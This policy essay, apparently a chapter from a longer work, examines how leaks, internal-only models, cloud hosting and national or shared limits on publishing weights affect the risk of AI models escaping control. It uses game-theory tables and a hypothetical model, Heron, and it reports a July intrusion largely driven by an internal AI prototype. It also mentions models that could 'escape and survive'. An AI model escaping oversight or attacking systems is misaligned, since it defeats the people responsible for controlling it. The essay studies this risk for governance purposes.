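Meta intended to share the weights of its first LLaMA models only with approved researchers, but they leaked on 4chan in early 2023 and spread by torrent, which lets people download files from one another without a central website. GitHub later removed a popular download script after Meta complained, but by then many people had copies of the weights.

A week after the leak, a programmer published software that ran the smallest of the four models on an ordinary laptop. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, to nearly everyone. The controls on the first generation had lasted about a week. Nothing terrible came of the leak, but even the largest model had only 65 billion parameters and could do very little by itself.

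At least one similar leak has happened since. In January 2024 a model called miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. There appears to be no confirmed public leak of a leading OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Both known leaks involved weights the developer had given to outsiders, so they are better evidence about the risk of sending copies to vetted users than about the security of a developer's own servers.

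The size of a modern model does little to stop people from copying it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in a little over three hours.

A public leak is visible, so researchers can study the model and cloud companies know what to look for. When a state agency or a criminal group secretly steals weights, regulators don't know how many copies exist, who runs them or how anyone has altered them. Holders of stolen weights also have a strong reason to hide accidents. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed treating the theft or leak of proprietary models as an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). This change might deter employees, but it would do little to stop a foreign intelligence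 service, and a company that feared punishment might not report a theft.

### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies at publication doesn't cover a model that its developer never publishes. The developer can still use that model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor.

Developers change how they release models when it suits them. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then published weights again with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, attributes the API-only release to business reasons. Outsiders could still use and test Qwen 3.6 through the API, but they may not know that a purely internal model exists, how many copies are running or what has gone wrong. The prototype behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was internal, and the public learned of the attack because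 Hugging Face detected it.

Keeping a model inside one company makes a loss of control easier to stop, because a single owner can switch the model off, but it also means far fewer people are looking for the model's faults. It's unclear how often a limit on releasing weights would lead developers to keep models internal, because most would want the income from hosting. They would be more likely to do so if the same rule also put heavy duties on hosted services. Regulators can partly cover internal models by attaching some duties to training or internal use. California's SB 53 does this to an extent by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

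### How much of this can regulators prevent?

Displacement is rarely complete. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so a developer that withholds one won't face hundreds of imitators. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders put their country roughly two years behind the United States in computing. These limits are a good reason to worry less about developers setting up abroad. But they don't prevent users from switching to a rival model or weights from leaking, because neither requires anyone to train anything, and one published rival is enough to supply every careless operator.

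The cost of hardware also offers protection for now, because the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity, according to Webster. But the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than thirty new laptop models can run AI models of about 120 billion parameters. The protection ends when an AI model of that size can escape and survive.

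Regulators can also target the websites that distribute weights. A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model, and the site could use the file's cryptographic hash to block identical copies. Altered copies are harder to block. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that Hugging Face had over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen in March. Checking 100 a day would take almost three years. Software could do much of the checking, because a lightly fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's. But merging models makes the resemblance harder to detect, and the weights of a new model trained on the original's answers may not resemble the original's at all.

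Withdrawing a model's published weights could do more to prevent a loss of control than to prevent misuse, provided it happens before other popular sites have copies. Transpacifica argues that withdrawal would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. That is true for a determined hacker, but less true for a careless operator, who may try whatever is on the front page of Hugging Face but won't search for a torrent.

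Cloud companies are probably a better place to intervene, because most people have to rent the chips for a large model. A company that sells access by the request knows which model it is serving. Moonshot and Alibaba have both sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models, according to Webster, so both developers should have a list of the larger hosts and could warn them about a fault. But a customer who rents bare machines can run anything on them, and the cloud company may see only a large bill and a lot of traffic. Intervening through cloud companies also wouldn't reach private clusters or hijacked servers.

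National rules can also move models from one cloud to another. The Straits Times reports that under China's draft rules, running a covered model overseas would count as an export, but Chinese providers could get automatic licences for deployments on infrastructure they own. The analyst Alex Colville thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies (Shivam). Some Chinese models might then move from American clouds to Chinese-owned data centres abroad, where American officials would be less likely to hear about an incident.

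### If China restricts its releases too

Most arguments about displacement assume that China will go on publishing its best models. Beijing has commercial and diplomatic reasons to do so, but *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS in October, took the draft export controls as a sign of a potential shift away from open weights. That shift is uncertain, because the draft promises automatic licences for open-source work, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later.

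Cheung and Wang had already suggested in August that the policy might come to let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when security risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Several Chinese experts told him that the Americans would probably be the first to experience a loss of control, which would give Beijing time to block its own releases. The July intrusion fits that prediction, though it evidently didn't persuade Beijing to stop open releases.

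If China did stop releasing open models, the obvious first choice for users who wanted newer ones would be Amazon's Ergo, which is not far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Shivam describes a coalition that Nvidia set up in March to develop open frontier models with Mistral, India's Sarvam and others. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. A Chinese limit could therefore send users to American models, just as an American limit would send them to Chinese ones.

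It would also make delays elsewhere more effective. If comparable open models arrived every twelve months on average instead of every four, a six-month delay would keep a model of that level from careless operators for about 4.7 months on average, up from about three. The delay would also do more harm to people who need their own copy, because they would have fewer alternatives. Lawfare compares countries that build on Chinese models with those that bought Chinese telephone networks. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power.

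### Separate limits and a shared one

Whether two countries would both withhold their models depends on what each expects to lose. In this example, the United States and China each have a model like Heron. A country that withholds its model loses 4 units in business and research. If either country publishes, careless operators everywhere get the model, and each country expects to lose 10 units as a result. The table shows the total losses.

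| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | US 4, China 4 | US 14, China 10 |
| **US publishes** | US 10, China 14 | US 10, China 10 |

With these numbers, each country prefers to withhold if it is confident that the other will, and to publish if it isn't. Neither gains by cheating on an agreement to withhold, so each needs only reassurance that the other will comply. But if a country that publishes alone also wins 8 units of business from its rival, its loss falls to 2, less than the 4 it loses when both withhold, so it gains by cheating. An agreement would then need penalties or some way to share the gains. If each country expected to lose only 3 from a release, neither would want an agreement. Most officials today may see a loss of control in roughly this way.

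A limit in one country is the quickest kind to adopt, and it can work while that country's developers are clearly ahead. Once they lose that lead, the limit mostly changes whose models people use.

Parallel national limits require no treaty, but each country's rule must catch its own developers' dangerous models, because any model that gets through is available to everybody. If three countries each had one such model, and each rule had an independent 80% chance of catching it, the chance that all three would stay unpublished would be only 51% (0.8³). Rules based on different measures would leave different gaps, though Heron falls below both the European computing threshold and the Chinese draft's size limits. Governments can also loosen a national limit quietly, or use one against another country in a trade dispute.

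An agreed international threshold would close some of those gaps. Compliance would be easier to check than with most arms agreements, because anyone can see when weights appear on a public website, but it would be harder to prove that a "leak" was deliberate or to find out how a company uses a model internally. A modest version might have both governments run the same escape test. If a model failed, its release would be delayed for three weeks while the other government repeated the test. The governments would have to share the test without sharing instructions for making a model escape, which might be difficult.

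The United States and China don't seem close to a common limit on publishing weights. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and a limit on publishing weights doesn't appear to have been part of the pledge. Days earlier the United States had tightened its controls on AI technology again, and China was threatening countermeasures,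 so neither side had much reason to trust the other's restraint.

### Heron and a foreign rival

A simple calculation shows when displacement defeats a restriction. Let *h* be the chance that an operator who runs the withheld model loses control of it in a given year, *k* the same chance for the substitute, and *s* the share of would-be users who switch to that substitute. For each would-be user, the restriction removes a risk of *h* and adds a risk of *s* × *k*. It makes matters worse if

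**s × k > h.**

Suppose an American company withholds Heron for six months, but Egret, an equally capable Chinese rival that is just as likely to escape, is already public. If nearly everyone who wanted Heron downloads Egret instead, *k* equals *h* and *s* is close to 1, so the restriction is almost useless.

Suppose the company has largely fixed Heron, so that *h* is 1 in 10,000, while Egret's rate is 5 in 10,000. Withholding Heron then increases the expected number of escapes if more than a fifth of its would-be users switch to Egret. With 1,000 would-be users and half of them switching, the expected number rises from 0.1 a year to 0.25. A rule based on size or nationality could cause this by accident, since it might cover Heron and miss Egret.

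Displacement is less of a problem for a short delay. In the version of Heron with ambiguous evidence, the developer wants three weeks for a better experiment. If no equally capable open model exists yet and the next one arrives after four months on average, the chance that it comes within those three weeks is about 16%. Few customers would rebuild their software around a weaker model for so short a time, and nobody would move a company to Singapore. People still downloaded GLM-5.3 in large numbers after Z.ai delayed it by eleven days.

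The experiment would be useful even if Egret came out in the second week, because the testers could run Egret through the same simulation and tell cloud companies what to look for. A six-month delay is much more likely to be undermined. The chance of a rival release in that time is about 78%, and customers would also have time to settle on another model, as would a determined developer to arrange publication elsewhere.
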